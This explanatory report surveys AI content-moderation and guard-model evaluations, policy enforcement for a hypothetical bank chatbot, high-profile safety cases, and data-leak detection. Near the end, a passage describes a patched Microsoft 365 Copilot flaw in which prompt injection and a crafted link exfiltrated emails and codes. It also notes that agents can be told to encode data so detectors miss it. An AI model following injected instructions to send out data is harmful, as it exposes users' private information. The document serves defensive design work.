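The 2025 paper gives different figures for OpenAI on ToxiGen, with a miss rate of 33.2% and a false positive rate of 5.6%. Those rates would mean an accuracy of about 81% on a balanced set, but the paper reports 70.3%. A preliminary version, *Watching the Watchers* (Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer, 2024), gives the miss rate as 56.0%. That rate and a false positive rate of 3.32% would produce both the accuracy and the F1 in the 2025 paper, so its two error rates were probably swapped and their decimal points misplaced.

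Part of the problem was the thresholds. On ToxiGen, OpenAI's classifier had an 87% chance of scoring a random hateful text above a random acceptable one, the best result of the five classifiers. But it often scored implicit hate too low to flag, so a customer who lowered the threshold would have caught more of it.

Results also depended on the test set. By the same ranking measure, Perspective scored 97% on Civil Comments, which Jigsaw itself had published, and between 70% and 83% on the other three.

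These error rates are now mostly out of date. The audit lists OpenAI's model as text-moderation-001, from March 2023, which OpenAI has since replaced. Microsoft and Jigsaw are shutting down the services that the researchers tested.

### Slurs without hate

To find out why the services made mistakes, Hartmann and colleagues masked words in misclassified texts and measured how the scores changed. Words for groups of people, such as "gay" and "Jews", often raised the scores of harmless texts, while positive words such as "lucky" and "health" lowered the scores of hateful texts below the threshold for flagging.

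Two of the researchers also read a sample of 928 false positives and 1,086 misses and recorded a likely cause for each. Counter-speech was the likely cause of 6% to 9% of the false positives, depending on the service. The share for reclaimed slurs was highest for OpenAI, at 10%. These are shares of the errors, so they don't show what share of counter-speech a service flags.

The readers also disagreed with some of the original labels. They judged the text hateful in 10% of their notes on OpenAI's supposed false positives and expressed doubt in another 13%. The actual false positive rates may therefore be somewhat lower than those in the table.

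In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) audited AutoMod, the machine-learning filter for live chat on the streaming site Twitch. They sent about 300,000 messages through private test channels in December 2024 and January 2025. AutoMod blocked up to 89.5% of harmless messages that used sensitive words to educate or encourage people. At its strictest setting, it flagged only 22% of hateful messages, and 6.8% of those in two sets of implicit hate. When the researchers added slurs to hateful messages that had got through, AutoMod removed all of them. Detection falls further when people deliberately try to evade a filter.

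AutoMod moderates human chat, so its results don't transfer directly to filters for AI systems. But *Omni-UBench*, an October 2026 benchmark for guard models that can handle images and other media as well as text, found that these newer models were still too sensitive to superficial wording.

### Groups, dialects and languages

Hartmann and colleagues tested for group bias by comparing scores for about 35,000 pairs of sentences that differed only in the group named, such as white people or Latino people. Words for LGBTQ people raised the hate score on all five services, and "gay" raised it by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. Words for Latino people usually lowered the score slightly. OpenAI's classifier appeared to be the least biased.

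A lower score can leave a group less protected. The services often missed hate against Latino, Asian and disabled people, and the researchers suspect that the training data contained too few examples of it. In the Twitch audit, AutoMod missed 98% of the hate against people with mental disabilities on some datasets. But Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen sentences about Jewish people, although only 200 were hateful.

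The evidence on dialect is weaker. Dialect made up 7% of the recorded causes of false positives for OpenAI and Amazon, 6% for Microsoft and 1% for Google. The audit also cites earlier research in which features of African American English were more strongly associated with hate speech than those of white-aligned English. But it did not compare matching texts in different dialects, so it can't show how much more often the classifiers would wrongly flag a speaker of African American English.

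For languages other than English, Hartmann and colleagues rely on earlier research, including studies of Hindi and Arabic, which often found that filters perform worse. Filters can also be too strict in other languages. Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, cited in the audit, reported that Perspective wrongly rated German text as more toxic. The audit and the test of professional prompts described next cover only English, so a company with German or Hindi users can't estimate its error rates from either.

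### Fraud and malpractice in technical language

Choi and colleagues built a test of 2,275 prompts about finance, medicine and law. They had GPT-4o write the prompts around technical terms from Wikipedia and told it to use professional language instead of openly harmful words in the harmful ones. The table compares F1 scores on this test with those on the test set OpenAI published in 2022.

| Filter | Professional prompts | OpenAI's test set |
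|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation API | 0.5% | 79.0% |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 14.1% | 80.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 71.1% | 79.1% |
| WildGuard | 84.4% | 72.0% |
| ExpGuard (the researchers' own model) | 93.3% | 77.3% |

The error rates the paper gives for other models imply that about 1,250 of the professional prompts were harmful. An F1 of 0.5% then means OpenAI's filter caught about three of them. Azure caught roughly 95, assuming it flagged few harmless prompts.

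#### How much the categories explain

Azure's categories don't cover much of this harm. In the full dataset, which includes the training examples, fraud and criminal planning make up about 97% of the harmful financial items. Violence, sexual content, hate, harassment and self-harm together make up 0.2% of the harmful items in finance, 5% in law and 25% in medicine.

If the test set has the same mix, about 115 of its 1,250 harmful prompts belong to those five categories, all of which Azure covers. A filter that caught all of those prompts and flagged nothing else would have a recall of about 9% and an F1 of about 17%. Azure's F1 of 14.1% is close to that. This is partly a coincidence, because Azure seems to have caught about 18 financial prompts, and only one or two would fit its categories. But most of the gap between Azure and WildGuard probably comes from harms that Azure doesn't claim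 to detect.

This explanation fits OpenAI less well. About 100 of the harmful medical prompts probably involved self-harm, violence or another category that OpenAI covers, but its filter caught about two medical prompts in total. OpenAI's current taxonomy also includes advice on illicit acts, which should cover many of the requests for help with fraud.

The researchers may have tested an older version without that category. They don't say which version they used, and they cite OpenAI's original paper on the service. On HarmBench, a set of 239 harmful prompts, OpenAI's F1 was 9.6%, which means it found only about 12 of them. OpenAI's current classifier did far better on plainly harmful requests in a newer test, so an older version seems likely. The 0.5% is therefore weak evidence about what a developer would get from the service today.

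On OpenAI's own test set, WildGuard missed only 4.2% of the unwanted texts but flagged 30.6% of the texts that OpenAI had labeled acceptable. Some of those flags may be correct under WildGuard's broader definition of harm.

#### Labels and home advantage

Some of the professional prompts are hard to classify as harmful or harmless. One example from the labelling process is a question about how to perform Durkan's test, a standard check for carpal tunnel syndrome that involves pressing on the wrist. Two of the three language models that sorted the examples labelled it unqualified professional advice, and the third labelled it harmless. Unqualified professional advice accounts for 27% of the harmful medical items in the full dataset, so a filter that allows ordinary medical questions could have much lower recall.

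Bank employees among the authors checked the financial labels and agreed closely with the models. They could see the models' labels while deciding, which may have increased the agreement. No doctors or lawyers checked the labels in the other two fields.

ExpGuard also had an advantage because its training data came from the same process as the test. When the researchers removed the professional examples from its training data, its F1 fell from 93.3% to 85.3%, about the same as WildGuard's. The advantage doesn't explain why OpenAI and Azure scored so far below WildGuard, which wasn't trained on data from that process.

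### A newer test of OpenAI's classifier

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 24 systems, including OpenAI's omni-moderation classifier, on 300 harmless prompts and 1,100 harmful ones, with 100 in each of 11 harm categories. The table shows five of the results for omni-moderation.

| Category | Harmful prompts detected |
|---|---|
| Physical harm | 95% |
| Hacking and malware | 90% |
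| Integrity, such as plagiarism, fake credentials and spam | 47% |
| Privacy, such as stalking and publishing personal data | 46% |
| Manipulation, such as scams and misinformation | 38% |

These results fit OpenAI's taxonomy much better than the 0.5% figure does. The classifier detected a good share of the prompts in each of the privacy, manipulation and academic dishonesty categories even though OpenAI has no category for them, perhaps because some of the requests also count as illicit. With 100 prompts per category, the three lower figures could each be off by about ten percentage points.

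Other filters covered the 11 categories more evenly, or at least did better overall. Qwen3Guard, in a strict mode that counts "controversial" content as harmful, detected 94.9% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. OpenAI's general-purpose open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, detected 93.5% when simply asked whether each prompt was harmful. A company worried about scams could therefore gain more by switching filters than by adjusting OpenAI's thresholds.

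The wording of the instruction affects the accuracy of general-purpose models. GPT-5.2's accuracy was 93.9% with a one-line instruction and 86.1% with a longer one that described its role as a moderator. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy rose from 74.5% to 84.5% with the longer instruction. The researchers used the short instruction for every model, so their ranking puts some models at a disadvantage.

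Researchers also found that a test can favour models related to the one that wrote its prompts. In an early run, a small Mistral model came first with about 97%. A modified Mistral model had written 380 of the harmful prompts, and the researchers suspected that the small model was detecting its style. After a different model reworded those prompts, the small model's score fell to 94%, while the other scores barely changed.

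The test is easier than real traffic because Waibl and colleagues left out borderline cases. Some of its prompts also come from public datasets, including OpenAI's 2022 test set, which developers may have used for training. High scores on this test are consistent with poor results on professional jargon.

### Whether bad counselling is a harm category

In *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran three filters on 258 transcripts of counselling between people. Earlier researchers had rated 154 of the sessions as high quality and 104 as low quality. Kim and colleagues also trained a Mistral model to recognise harmful replies from therapists.

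The paper reports recall and balanced accuracy, which is the average of recall and the share of acceptable content that a filter passes. The last column below is calculated from those two figures.

| Filter | Share flagged | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI omni-moderation | 2% | 9% | 3% |
| ShieldGemma | 1% | 3% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 28% | 34% | 33% |
| The researchers' Mistral model | Not given | 51% | 35% |

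Llama Guard flagged harmful and acceptable content at almost the same rate, so its flags were almost useless for judging the quality of the counselling. About 90% of the flags were for specialised advice, which Meta defines to include any specialised medical advice. Therapists give suggestions in good sessions as well as bad ones, so an operator who left that category on would block the kind of content a counselling chatbot is meant to provide. With the category off, Llama Guard would have flagged only about 3% of the material.

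OpenAI's recall of 9% is harder to interpret because the paper describes two different standards. The annotators labelled the transcripts using OpenAI's categories, such as self-harm and harassment, but the recall figures are for "toxic therapist responses", which include replies that are dismissive or otherwise inappropriate. For example, telling a grieving client to get over it is dismissive, but it isn't a threat, harassment or encouragement of self-harm. OpenAI doesn't claim to detect replies like this, and none of its 13 categories describes them.

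The low recall finding is still useful to someone who runs a counselling chatbot, because it shows that a general moderation filter can't check the quality of the advice. But it doesn't mean the filter misses 91% of the content it was designed to find.

The sample of harmful cases may also be very small. The paper doesn't give the number, but all four recall figures match multiples of 1/35. If there were 35 cases, OpenAI's filter caught three, and its true recall could plausibly be between about 2% and 23%. The figures are also inconsistent, because a filter that flags 9% of harmful content and 3% of acceptable content can't flag only 2% overall. The recall calculation may therefore cover a different set of items.

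Two annotators labelled the first 25 transcripts together, with substantial agreement. They then divided the rest, so most labels reflect one person's judgement.

Kim and colleagues began with the opposite concern, that filters would stop chatbots from discussing painful subjects. OpenAI's 2% flag rate is mildly reassuring on that point, but it doesn't separate out sessions about suicide or abuse, where a wrongful block would matter most.

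### False positives in ordinary use

Tests of harmful content get most of the attention, but most chatbot users will encounter a filter only when it wrongly flags harmless content. In BELLS-O, the best filters flagged almost none of the harmless prompts. However, those prompts were unmistakably harmless by design, and there were only 300, so a filter that flagged none of them could still have a false positive rate of about 1%.

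Choi and colleagues provide a more realistic measure by testing guard models on ToxicChat, a set of prompts that people sent to Vicuna, an early open chatbot. The table compares those results with results on XSTest, whose harmless prompts are written to look dangerous. Aegis-Guard comes in two versions, one that treats borderline content as unsafe ("defensive") and one that treats it as safe ("permissive").

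| Guard model | Harmless ToxicChat prompts flagged | Harmful ToxicChat prompts missed | Harmless XSTest prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma | 1.9% | 42.5% | 17.2% |
| Aegis-Guard, permissive | 3.4% | 38.1% | 20.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 5.1% | 50.0% | 3.2% |
| ExpGuard | 7.1% | 11.9% | 10.8% |
| WildGuard | 9.7% | 8.8% | 1.2% |
| Aegis-Guard, defensive | 12.0% | 12.4% | 35.2% |

WildGuard had the lowest false positive rate in the table on XSTest but the second highest on real prompts. ShieldGemma did badly on XSTest but best on real prompts. An operator who chose a filter by its XSTest score could therefore block far more ordinary messages than expected. XSTest's trick questions, such as those about "killing" a computer process, test one kind of mistake and don't cover the roleplay, crude jokes and half-finished sentences that real users write.

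The two versions of Aegis-Guard differ in how they treat borderline content. The version that counts it as unsafe missed 12.4% of harmful prompts, compared with 38.1% for the other, but its false positive rate was more than three times as high.

Even the lower false positive rates in the table could mean that most flags are wrong. If 3.4% of a chatbot's traffic were unwanted, as in OpenAI's 2022 sample, and the error rates on ToxicChat held, about three-quarters of the flags from both Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard would be false. WildGuard would, however, catch nearly twice as much of the harmful content. Choi and colleagues give no false positive rates for OpenAI or Azure, only F1 scores on ToxicChat of 25.4% for OpenAI and 57.6% for Azure. These don't show whether the low scores come from missing harmful prompts or flagging harmless ones.

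## Enforcing a company's own policy

A vendor's harm categories rarely match a company's own rules, so the company has to choose a detector for each rule and decide what follows a flag. Suppose a bank gives its customers a chat assistant and writes four rules for it:

1. Nobody may use the assistant to harass anyone, and the assistant must not harass customers.
2. The assistant must not give personal investment advice.
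3. The assistant is only for banking questions.
4. Anyone who may be at risk gets the chance to talk to a person.

### From rules to checks

These rules are still too vague for a filter. "Personal investment advice" could include explaining what an index fund is, which the bank wants the assistant to do. A more workable rule would forbid telling a customer to buy, sell or keep a particular investment, allow general explanations, and give examples of both. The wording also determines whether the filter should check the customer's question or the assistant's answer. A customer who asks "Should I put my savings into shares?" hasn't broken the rule. Only the answer can contain advice, so the bank checks that.

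The rules can also conflict. An off-topic filter might turn away someone who writes "I can't keep up with the debt and I don't want to be here any more", because the message doesn't ask a banking question. The fourth rule therefore has to take priority over the third.

The table shows one possible design. The thresholds are invented starting points that the bank would adjust after testing each detector on its own messages.

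| | Harassment | Investment advice | Off-topic use | Person at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text checked | Messages and answers | Answers | Messages | Messages |
| Detector | OpenAI's two harassment categories | Policy-reading classifier | Language model given the bank's scope | OpenAI's self-harm categories and a policy-reading classifier |
| Threshold | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Action | Warn the customer, or block the answer | Replace the answer and offer an adviser | Explain what the assistant can do | Show a helpline and offer a person |
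| Log entry | Text, score and action | Answer, version of the rule and action | Daily count, without text | Time, score and whether a person replied |
| Appeal | Staff review the warning | An adviser reviews the answer | A button marked "This is about my account" | The customer can decline help and have the record corrected |

The last rule needs a second detector because none of OpenAI's categories covers a customer who says that a relative is controlling her money.

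*A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* criticises existing off-topic filters for high false positive rates. For a new assistant with no real traffic to test on, it proposes describing the problem in detail and having a language model write varied training and test prompts from the description. The bank could also use old call-centre questions, which would include the spelling mistakes and half-explained problems that a language model might leave out. Ready-made policy prompts need the same testing. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Catalog* recommends using its sample prompts only as a starting point.

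### Configuring OpenAI's Guardrails library

OpenAI's Guardrails is a software library that takes the place of the usual code for calling OpenAI's models and runs the developer's chosen checks on every call. OpenAI divides the checks into three stages: pre-flight, input and output. Adapted from the sample in OpenAI's *Off Topic Prompts*, the bank's third rule might have these settings:

| Setting | The bank's choice |
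|---|---|
| Model that judges each message | GPT-5 |
| Lowest confidence that triggers a flag | 0.7 |
| Scope of the assistant, in plain language | "Help for customers of a retail bank: accounts, cards, payments, loans and money worries." |

The model's decisions depend mostly on how the scope is described. If the description left out "money worries", the model might classify a message about unpayable debt as outside the bank's scope.

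The sample result in the same guide is confusing because it shows a confidence of 0.85 and a threshold of 0.7, yet the `flagged` field is false. The guide defines `flagged` as whether the content fits the business's scope, which would make "false" mean off-topic. A developer should test the check on a few messages with obvious answers before relying on either field.

OpenAI's sample configuration for its moderation check lists only hate, violence, self-harm and sexual, so a bank that copied it would not check for harassment. It would also leave out self-harm/intent, which is a separate option. If the list is omitted, the library checks every category. The configuration has no threshold setting, so the bank would need its own code to read the scores and apply the 0.8 and 0.2 thresholds in the table.

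### What to do with a flag

The mildest action, which suits a new rule, is to annotate the message without changing anything for the user. The bank could annotate off-topic messages for two weeks and read a sample before refusing any. A warning is stronger but still leaves the choice to the user. It may stop someone who has lost their temper, but it also shows a determined abuser which wording the filter detects.

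Blocking a request prevents the harm but also stops the assistant from helping the customer. If the assistant gives no reason, customers will probably rephrase the question and try again. OpenAI's *How to use guardrails* suggests that off-topic checks tell people which subjects the model can help with.

The application can rewrite an answer by redacting part of it, substituting a fixed text or asking the model to try again. A fixed text is predictable, but a second attempt is new output, so the bank has to check it too and limit the number of attempts. Rewriting a customer's message is riskier, because the model would then answer something the customer didn't write.

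Handing a conversation to a person works only if someone is available. If the bank receives 100,000 messages a day and flags 1% for a handover, staff must take 1,000 conversations. At ten minutes each, that is about 167 hours of work, or about 21 eight-hour shifts. The bank also needs an alternative for the middle of the night, such as an open telephone line. Some cases can't wait for bank staff. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* advises developers to refer a child in imminent danger to the emergency services and tell the child how to reach them.

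Restricting an account is the most severe of these actions and needs the most certainty. A bank should suspend only the customer's access to the chat, since a false positive that locked them out of their money could make them miss a rent payment. According to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, the company considers legal requirements, the severity of the violation and past violations before it acts. Users can appeal by email or through its support service, and OpenAI reverses the action if the appeal succeeds.

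### When the check itself fails

Suppose the moderation service returns an error instead of scores for 0.1% of the bank's 100,000 daily messages, and 3% of all messages break a rule. If the bank lets the unscored messages through (fails open), about three violations a day go unchecked. If it blocks them (fails closed), it stops those three but also blocks about 97 messages that break no rule.

Whether a check should fail open or closed depends on the rule it enforces. The off-topic check can fail open because an off-topic question does little damage. The investment check should fail closed, because a wrong recommendation could cost a customer their savings, while asking them to try again delays them by a minute. Neither option works for someone at risk, because blocking the message would shut that person out and letting it through would leave the risk unflagged. While that check is down,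 the bank could show the helpline and offer to connect the customer to a person with every answer.

A company may never notice the defaults its vendor has chosen. DataRobot's *Moderations guardrails*, a guide for the company's AI platform, describes a default timeout of ten seconds per check, after which the content goes through unless the developer has chosen to block it. If the bank ran four such checks one after another and all timed out, a customer would wait 40 seconds for an unfiltered answer. Letting content through after a timeout also gives attackers a reason to cause timeouts, for example with very long messages.

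The bank's code has to treat an error as a third result, separate from "flagged" and "not flagged". It can then log the failure, keep the message briefly and check it again once the service recovers.

### Audit logs and their privacy cost

An audit log lets the bank reconstruct a decision after a complaint. It should record the time, the rule and its version, the detector and its version, the score, the threshold, the action and the name of any reviewer. Without the version numbers, the bank can't tell whether a wrong decision came from a rule it has since corrected. OpenAI suggests using the category flags and scores for audit trails and human review queues.

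None of those fields contains the customer's words, but a developer can easily store those words by accident. Results from OpenAI's Guardrails library include a field called `checked_text` that holds the original message, even when the check found nothing wrong. A developer who saves the whole result would create a second archive of every customer conversation, including any account numbers or medical details.

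Keeping only flagged text is better but still intrusive. If the bank flags 1% of its messages and stores them for 90 days, it holds 90,000 flagged messages at any time. For a rare category such as self-harm, most flags will be false positives. A customer who asked about life insurance might have a suicide flag in the bank's records, which could harm them if it reached someone deciding on a loan. The bank should keep these entries away from its lending systems and delete them early.

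Deleting too much also causes problems. Customers can't effectively appeal a warning if nobody can see what they wrote, and one side of a conversation can mislead. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes a Brazilian farmer whom police arrested after OpenAI passed information about his chats to the FBI. The police accused him of discussing plans to kill his son and attack officers. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI supplied only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. A log meant to support serious action should therefore keep both sides of the conversation.

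OpenAI limits who can read flagged conversations. *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes reviewers who work in secure systems with limited access to user information. They look at the surrounding conversation and the user's past behaviour, because an automated flag may miss the user's intent. This context makes their judgements fairer, but it also means they can see far more than the message that triggered the flag.

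### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They allege that OpenAI's systems flagged hundreds of his messages to ChatGPT for self-harm, but that the company never ended a conversation or involved another person in response. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. It told the court that the chatbot had repeatedly directed him to crisis services and people he trusted, and that he had violated its terms by bypassing its safeguards.

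Both accounts could be accurate, because a system can show a helpline after every flag and still respond to the hundredth message exactly as it did to the first. The bank's design has the same weakness, because it treats each message separately. The bank could count each customer's flags and have a trained person review the conversation after the third flag, but it would then have to keep a record of possible suicide risk long enough to count the flags.

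OpenAI acknowledged in April 2026 that some risks become clear only over a long conversation or across several. It said it had improved ChatGPT's ability to recognise such patterns and would soon let adult users name a trusted contact who could be notified if the user might need support.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and half-brother at home, six people at a school, and then herself. OpenAI's automated system had flagged her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. The flag was for "gun violence activity and planning", according to one of the lawsuits described in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026).

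O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the company's response in a letter to Canada's AI minister. After the automated flag, human reviewers banned the user's account in June 2025 but did not contact the police, because they saw no "credible and imminent planning" that met OpenAI's threshold for a referral. The user opened a second account, which OpenAI's system for catching repeat offenders missed. OpenAI found it only after the attacker's name became public, and then gave it to the police. *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the Canadian police confirmed OpenAI contacted them after the attack.

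The filter therefore worked in this case, but the response that followed had weaknesses. The ban removed one account but did not stop the person from using ChatGPT. Nobody can know whether calling the police in June 2025 would have prevented the attack.

The victims' lawyers dispute how OpenAI reached its decision. An early lawsuit alleges that about 12 employees saw an imminent risk and recommended calling the police, but that the company's leaders "rebuffed" them, according to the Lethbridge Herald (2026). Thirty more complaints, filed on September 2, 2026, allege that the public relations team overruled the safety staff. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond this was false and public relations played no part in such decisions. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

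In September OpenAI filed dozens of motions to dismiss the victims' lawsuits (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). British Columbia sued OpenAI a few days later, and it too alleges that the company's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police (Law360, *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*). The province's attorney general also said that OpenAI had refused to give the government the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). An internal log of who recommended what and who decided could settle much of this argument.

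OpenAI has since changed its rules for referring users to the police. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases, and a user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time before OpenAI refers them. O'Leary wrote that, under the new rules, OpenAI would report the June 2025 account if the company discovered it today.

A lower bar for referrals also exposes more people to mistaken ones. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026 and said they were helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo points out that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison and didn't say how many led to arrests or charges. The Brazilian farmer spent 54 days in custody before his release with an electronic tag. A court has yet to settle the facts that would determine whether his case was a success or a false positive. OpenAI has promised a safety report every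 six months from early 2027, but it hasn't committed to publishing error rates.

### ChatGPT's warnings and suspensions

In November 2026 OpenAI introduced a response to people who use ChatGPT to seek material that sexualises children, combining several of the actions above. A warning interrupts the user, explains the consequences and points them to specialist help. OpenAI also removes the conversation and suspends access to ChatGPT for 24 hours, though the specialist support stays available, according to Newsroom America. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, account closure or a report to the authorities. Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026) also reports a 24-hour suspension.

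A plain block leaves people who might accept help with nowhere to go, which is its main fault. Keeping support open during the pause avoids this. OpenAI took advice from abuse-prevention charities and academics, whose advice drew on an independent evaluation of a trial of deterrent messages, but a trial of messages can't show what the suspension adds.

A user who is falsely flagged loses a day's access and a conversation. Survivors and researchers who write about abuse are probably most at risk. OpenAI's *UK Online Safety Act* page sets a target of 10 business days for reviewing appeals, so a 24-hour suspension could end long before anyone reviews the appeal. The appeal would still matter if an uncorrected first violation made the next penalty longer.

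OpenAI is more cautious about violence, where fiction, news and anger can all resemble a threat. Under changes it announced on October 30, ChatGPT will be able to end a chat in which someone appears fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account after several such chats, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). OpenAI will also notify parents with linked accounts when a teenager breaks its rules on violence, according to Moon's *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off* (2026).

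### Filters at work

If the bank gave its employees a similar assistant, the logs would contain their questions about illness, pay disputes or how to leave for a competitor. Critics of workplace filters call this logging surveillance, and employees who must use the assistant to do their jobs can't really consent to it. Employees who know that someone may read their questions could also avoid asking about depression or reporting a manager.

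The bank has its own reasons to check these conversations. It must protect its customers' data, deal with harassment among its staff and, in many countries, keep records of certain business communications. An automatic filter that stores nothing about unflagged messages is less intrusive than a manager who reads transcripts, although employees have to trust the bank's description of how the filter works.

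European human rights law accepts some monitoring but sets conditions. *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017) concerned an engineer whose employer had read his private messages on a work account and dismissed him. The European Court of Human Rights found that Romania's courts had failed to protect his privacy. Among other things, they had not established whether he had been warned about the monitoring in advance or whether the employer could have used a less intrusive method.

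By that standard, the bank's four rules would not all justify the same monitoring of staff. A check for harassment has a clear purpose, and a reviewer needs to see the message to judge it fairly. The bank can enforce the off-topic rule without collecting names, because the assistant can decline the question and add one to a daily count. For an employee at risk, the bank could show a helpline and offer a confidential conversation with an occupational health nurse, without telling the manager. OpenAI's parental controls are similar. Parents can't read their teenager's chats, and if reviewers find signs of acute distress, OpenAI gives the parents only the information they need to help.

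## Preventing data leaks

Data loss prevention (DLP) tools look for confidential data and try to stop it from leaving an organisation. Much of this is personal data, often called PII, which identifies someone. The rest includes passwords, source code and business plans. For example, a bank employee who pastes a customer's complaint into a public chatbot may give the customer's account number to another company without breaking any of the bank's four rules.

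### Three ways out

Employees can leak secrets by pasting them into a chatbot. Bloomberg reported in May 2023 that Samsung had banned staff from using generative AI tools after employees uploaded sensitive code to ChatGPT. To prevent such leaks, a filter has to run before the text leaves the company, for example in the employee's browser or on a gateway that carries the company's internet traffic. A check by the chatbot's provider comes too late, and sending the text to an outside moderation service first also gives the secret to another company. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) describes a free model for finding personal data and passwords that avoids this problem because it can run on a laptop or in a web browser. None of these filters can check what an employee types on a personal phone.

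A model can also reveal data from documents or from its training. A chatbot that searches company files might quote a salary list to someone who shouldn't see it. The first defence is to let the chatbot retrieve only files that the person asking could open. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, does this. A filter can then check both the retrieved passages and the answer, as NVIDIA's *Presidio Integration* describes. An application that shows or stores the model's written reasoning needs to check that too. *Safer Reasoning Traces* (2026) examines how personal data leaks through this reasoning.

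Leaks from training data are harder to catch. A model trained on customer conversations may repeat one customer's details to another, a risk that *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) investigates. An output filter can recognise a name but can't determine whether it came from the training data or the current user, so removing personal data before training is safer.

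An agent can send data out through a tool, such as by emailing it or opening a web address that contains it. A check on the final answer would miss this, so the filter has to check what the agent is about to send. OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026) describes a flaw, since patched, that let attackers steal emails and authentication codes with a specially written link. The attack combined prompt injection with weaknesses in web security. An attacker may also tell an agent to encode the data first, which would hide it from most detectors. Limiting the addresses the agent can contact helps even when the filter can't read the data.

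### Why a harm classifier doesn't help

A list of customers' addresses contains nothing hateful or violent, so a harm classifier is unlikely to flag it. Whether it is a leak depends on who owns the data and who is about to receive it. For example, a customer's phone number is private even though it has the same format as the public number on the bank's website.

Vendors use separate detectors for personal data and harmful content. Azure treats personal data as a separate risk from its four harm categories, and IBM's *Filtering foundation model content with AI guardrails* describes a personal-data filter alongside the one for harmful language. Setting the harmful-language filter to its strictest level would not stop leaks of personal data.

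### Patterns and checksums

Data with a fixed format is the easiest to find. A regular expression can look for 16 digits in a row, and a checksum can then rule out most numbers that only look like payment cards. Card numbers use the Luhn check:

1. Starting from the right, double every second digit.
2. If a doubled digit comes to more than 9, subtract 9.
3. Add up all the digits. The number passes if the total is a multiple of 10.

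Software developers use the number 4111 1111 1111 1111 for testing. Doubling changes the 4 to 8 and seven of the 1s to 2s, which add up to 22. The other eight 1s bring the total to 30, so the number passes.

One in ten random 16-digit numbers also passes the checksum, because for any first 15 digits, exactly one final digit makes the total a multiple of 10. A filter that relied on the checksum alone would mistake about a tenth of a shop's random 16-digit order numbers for card numbers. Checking that the first digits belong to a real card brand removes some of these errors, and checking nearby words can remove more.

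Microsoft Purview, a suite of data protection tools, uses all of these clues. According to Microsoft's *Credit card number*, a number that passes the checks gets high confidence only if an expiry date or a keyword such as "credit card" appears within 300 characters of it. But the keywords also include "transaction number" and "reference number", so an order number that looks like a card number could get high confidence because it is labelled "reference number".

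The detector also ignores reserved test numbers. An administrator who tests a new rule with 4111 1111 1111 1111 will probably see no match and may think the rule is broken.

Checksums can cause misses as well. If a customer mistypes one digit of a card number, the Luhn check always fails, even though the other 15 digits are correct. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (Hsu and Berlin, 2026) presents a detector from Cisco that relies on context and leaves checksums to later stages. Under its definitions, "My credit card number is 1234-5678-9012-3456" contains a card number even though the number is invalid, while "Your order number is 4111 1111 1111 1111" does not.

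Many identifiers have no checksum. US passport numbers and Social Security numbers both have nine digits, and US bank account numbers have 8 to 17, so the same nine digits could be any of the three. Presidio, an open-source toolkit that Microsoft originally developed, looks for nearby words to help tell them apart, according to Microsoft's *PII entities supported by Presidio*.

### Names and context

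Names and addresses don't follow a fixed format, but named-entity recognition can find them by using a trained model to mark each stretch of text that refers to a person, place or other thing. Privacy Filter works similarly and marks eight types of detail, including names, addresses, account numbers and passwords. It is meant to mark only details that identify a private person, so it should ignore a company's public phone number. Hsu and Berlin's detector marks both private and public details, and the application using it must then select the ones that matter.

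These models depend on context, which a short message may not provide. OpenAI tested Privacy Filter on phone numbers with and without a phrase such as "my home landline number". The model found 92% of the numbers when the phrase came before the number, 57% when it came after and 32% when the number appeared alone. The model also had trouble when a user introduced a code word for an account number and gave the number much later in the conversation.

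### Fingerprints and labels

A company can also search for the exact records it wants to protect. It hashes every customer's account number, and the filter hashes the numbers in each message and looks for a match. An order number then causes a false positive only if it matches a customer's account number. As with image hashes, the filter doesn't need the originals, but plain hashes offer little protection for short numbers. Someone who stole the hashes of nine-digit numbers could recover the numbers by hashing all one billion possibilities, so the company should mix a secret key into each hash.

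Large lists need a compact form. Microsoft's *System classifications supported in Data Map* mentions Bloom filters, which are small tables that can show whether an item is probably in a large set. They sometimes give false positives but never miss an item that is in the set. For documents, a filter can hash overlapping runs of words to recognise a paragraph copied from a contract, though it would not recognise a paraphrase.

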